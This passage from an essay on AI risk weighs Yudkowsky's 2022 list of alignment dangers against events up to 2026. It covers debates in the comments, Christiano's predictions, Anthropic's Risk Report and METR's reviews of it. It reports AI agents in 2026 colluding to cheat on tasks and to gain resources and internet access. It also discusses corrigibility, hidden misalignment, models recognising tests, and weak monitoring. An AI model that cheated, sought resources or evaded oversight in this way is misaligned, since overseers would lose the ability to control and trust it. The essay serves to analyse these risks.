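They ticked items 1 and 2, on how far AI could surpass people, and item 5, on why building only weak AIs isn't enough. They also ticked items 13 and 14, on problems that appear late, and the basic claim about inner alignment in item 16. They thought at least three others were wrong:

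- **Item 4**, that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. The reader thought governments could prevent it for well over two years if they were serious, because training the leading models takes more and more resources and the cooperation of a great many people.
- **Item 8**, that an AI good at the tasks developers want will also be good at tasks they don't want. Developers spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the others.
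- **Item 30**, that people can't check the work of an AI able to do what they can't. The reader's AI tools were much better at computer security than they were, but did nothing they couldn't have understood if somebody had explained it.

The reader also criticised many items for wording that sounds specific but isn't. Yudkowsky never said how powerful "sufficiently powerful" is, or how far "far out-of-distribution" is. In item 12, for example, he wrote that operating at a much higher level of intelligence is a drastic change. That is true, but developers don't go from GPT-3 to a superintelligence in one step. They need methods that keep working at each step from one model to the next, and Yudkowsky didn't say at which step those methods will fail. In item 15 he predicted that sudden gains in ability will break many safeguards at once, and the reader replied that no such gains had arrived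 yet.

The reader was least sure about item 23, on corrigibility. Some existing AI agents understand why an AI might resist correction, yet in ordinary use they accept new instructions halfway through a task without resisting. This is real evidence against the item, though the shutdown experiments described earlier qualify it.

The liveliest argument in the comments was about item 8, which the eight DeepMind researchers had mostly agreed with in 2022. If the reader is right that item 8 has failed, developers could train AIs to be very good at catching cheats and reviewing other AIs' work without also making them good at taking over. A critic replied that nobody can push an AI far ahead in one field without improving it in all of them. He also thought developers had the balance backwards, since their AIs were excellent at programming and poor at the conceptual work alignment needs.

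Another participant sided with the reader because OpenAI's early reasoning models had improved strikingly little outside the subjects they were trained on. They all agreed that figures would settle the disagreement. AI companies could test this part of the verdict by measuring how much training on software improves a model at law. They probably have, but they don't publish the results.

A third person argued that AI had produced more impressive published results in safety research than in making AIs more capable. The critic answered that those results weren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. That may be true, but if critics can always exclude successes this way, no amount of progress will count. They would need to say in advance which results would count.

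### Whether Christiano predicted better

The reader mainly concluded that the past four years had matched Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train AIs on many short tasks and gradually extend them to longer ones. He had also expected AIs to be useful in research, working closely with people, well before any AI could invent nanotechnology on its own. By 2026 that was a good description of how people built and used AI.

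Yudkowsky often answers such comparisons by saying that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reader accepted this in principle, but noted that other people had predicted the path quite well and had used those predictions to argue with him about where it would land. The reader concluded that these people might understand rockets better than Yudkowsky does.

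Commenters objected that "those people" mostly meant Christiano and that his lead was small. He had lost the Olympiad wager, and one commenter reported a recent conversation in which he gave only a 40% chance of a gradual takeoff as he defined it. Another commenter replied that they and several others had agreed with Christiano at the time. If they had relied on MIRI's writings, they would have expected an AI that improved itself from almost nothing within days or months. But it wasn't clear whether MIRI had ever predicted this or only warned that it was possible, and a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky had left the speed of takeoff open.

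On balance, Christiano seems to have described the years from 2022 to 2026 better, partly because the other side didn't describe them. This is a good reason to trust him more about the next few years, though it isn't very comforting, given how soon he now thinks superintelligence could arrive. His record also supports his own view of the danger more than the view that there is none.

### Two readings of 2026

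On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues reviewed how well its argument had aged. They emphasized that summer's incidents, in which groups of AI agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and to gain resources and internet access. They took these as a sign that events were moving in the direction the book had warned about.

The incidents fit the old idea of instrumental convergence, since nobody had asked the agents to seek resources or internet access. They fit less well the story of a misaligned AI that behaves perfectly until it is sure of winning, because these agents misbehaved when they had no chance of taking over, and people caught them. Bensinger and colleagues had allowed for this by predicting that the first attempts at deception would be clumsy. That prediction is reasonable, but it means MIRI's theory could have accommodated either clumsy misbehaviour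 or none.

Anyone who counts the summer's incidents as evidence for the pessimistic theory also has to accept that a quiet summer would have been evidence against it. If such incidents had a 30% chance of happening by September 2026 under the pessimistic theory and a 10% chance under the optimistic one, they triple the odds in favour of the pessimistic theory. A quiet summer would have cut the original odds by about a fifth. That is a small reduction, but the quiet years from 2022 to 2025 should each have lowered the odds too.

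*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the events of summer 2026 made the danger feel real to one person. The writer had found the June list intellectually convincing in 2022, but it hadn't felt real. After reading more, the writer became less and less impressed by MIRI's view and was underwhelmed by the book. This change in one person's feelings is weak evidence about which of the arguments was right.

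Some people have become more hopeful over the same years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) measures the field's progress against the June list and finds that much of it is recent. The assessments of Anthropic's models give a more detached judgement of where things stood.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One reason it gave for thinking that they had no severe hidden misalignment was that earlier models hadn't seemed to have any. Items 12 to 14 warn against this kind of inference. Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that a model's abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

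METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if the risk were higher.

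The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. They came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, because of examples it had kept out of the public version.

Both sides can accept these findings. MIRI never claimed that an AI too weak to take over would do so. Christiano and Barnett would say that limited models give people time to find and fix problems. But the review weakens the common optimistic argument that the lack of a catastrophe so far shows that alignment methods work. If the models were harmless mainly because they were limited, their record is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

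Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they expect alignment to be. If Anthropic's approach can solve alignment, the company mostly needs to run its operations better, which it could do. If alignment is far too hard for that approach, the outlook is grim for everyone, and better monitoring won't change that.

The models may not stay limited for long. In November, METR published a second study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on whether AIs were speeding up AI research. METR's staff had much fuller access than they had for the first study. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
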